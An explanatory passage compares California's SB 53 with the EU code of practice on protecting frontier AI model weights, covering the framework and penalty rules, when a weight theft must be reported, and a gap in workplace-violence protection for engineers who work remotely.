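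California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for this. The law doesn't prescribe background checks or approval by two people, so a company could comply with a fairly weak plan if it described the plan accurately and followed it. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size, though the publicity might hurt more.

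The two texts also differ on what a company must report after a theft. Signatories of the EU code must report serious security breaches, including the copying of weights, within days. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so espionage alone might not qualify. Neither text covers the theft of an unpublished training method in as much detail as the theft of weights.

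Neither requires a lab to protect employees' homes or families. A separate California law requires most employers to have a written plan against workplace violence, but it exempts employees who work remotely from a place they choose. As a result, the plan covers a threat that an engineer receives at the office but may not cover the same threat received at home.
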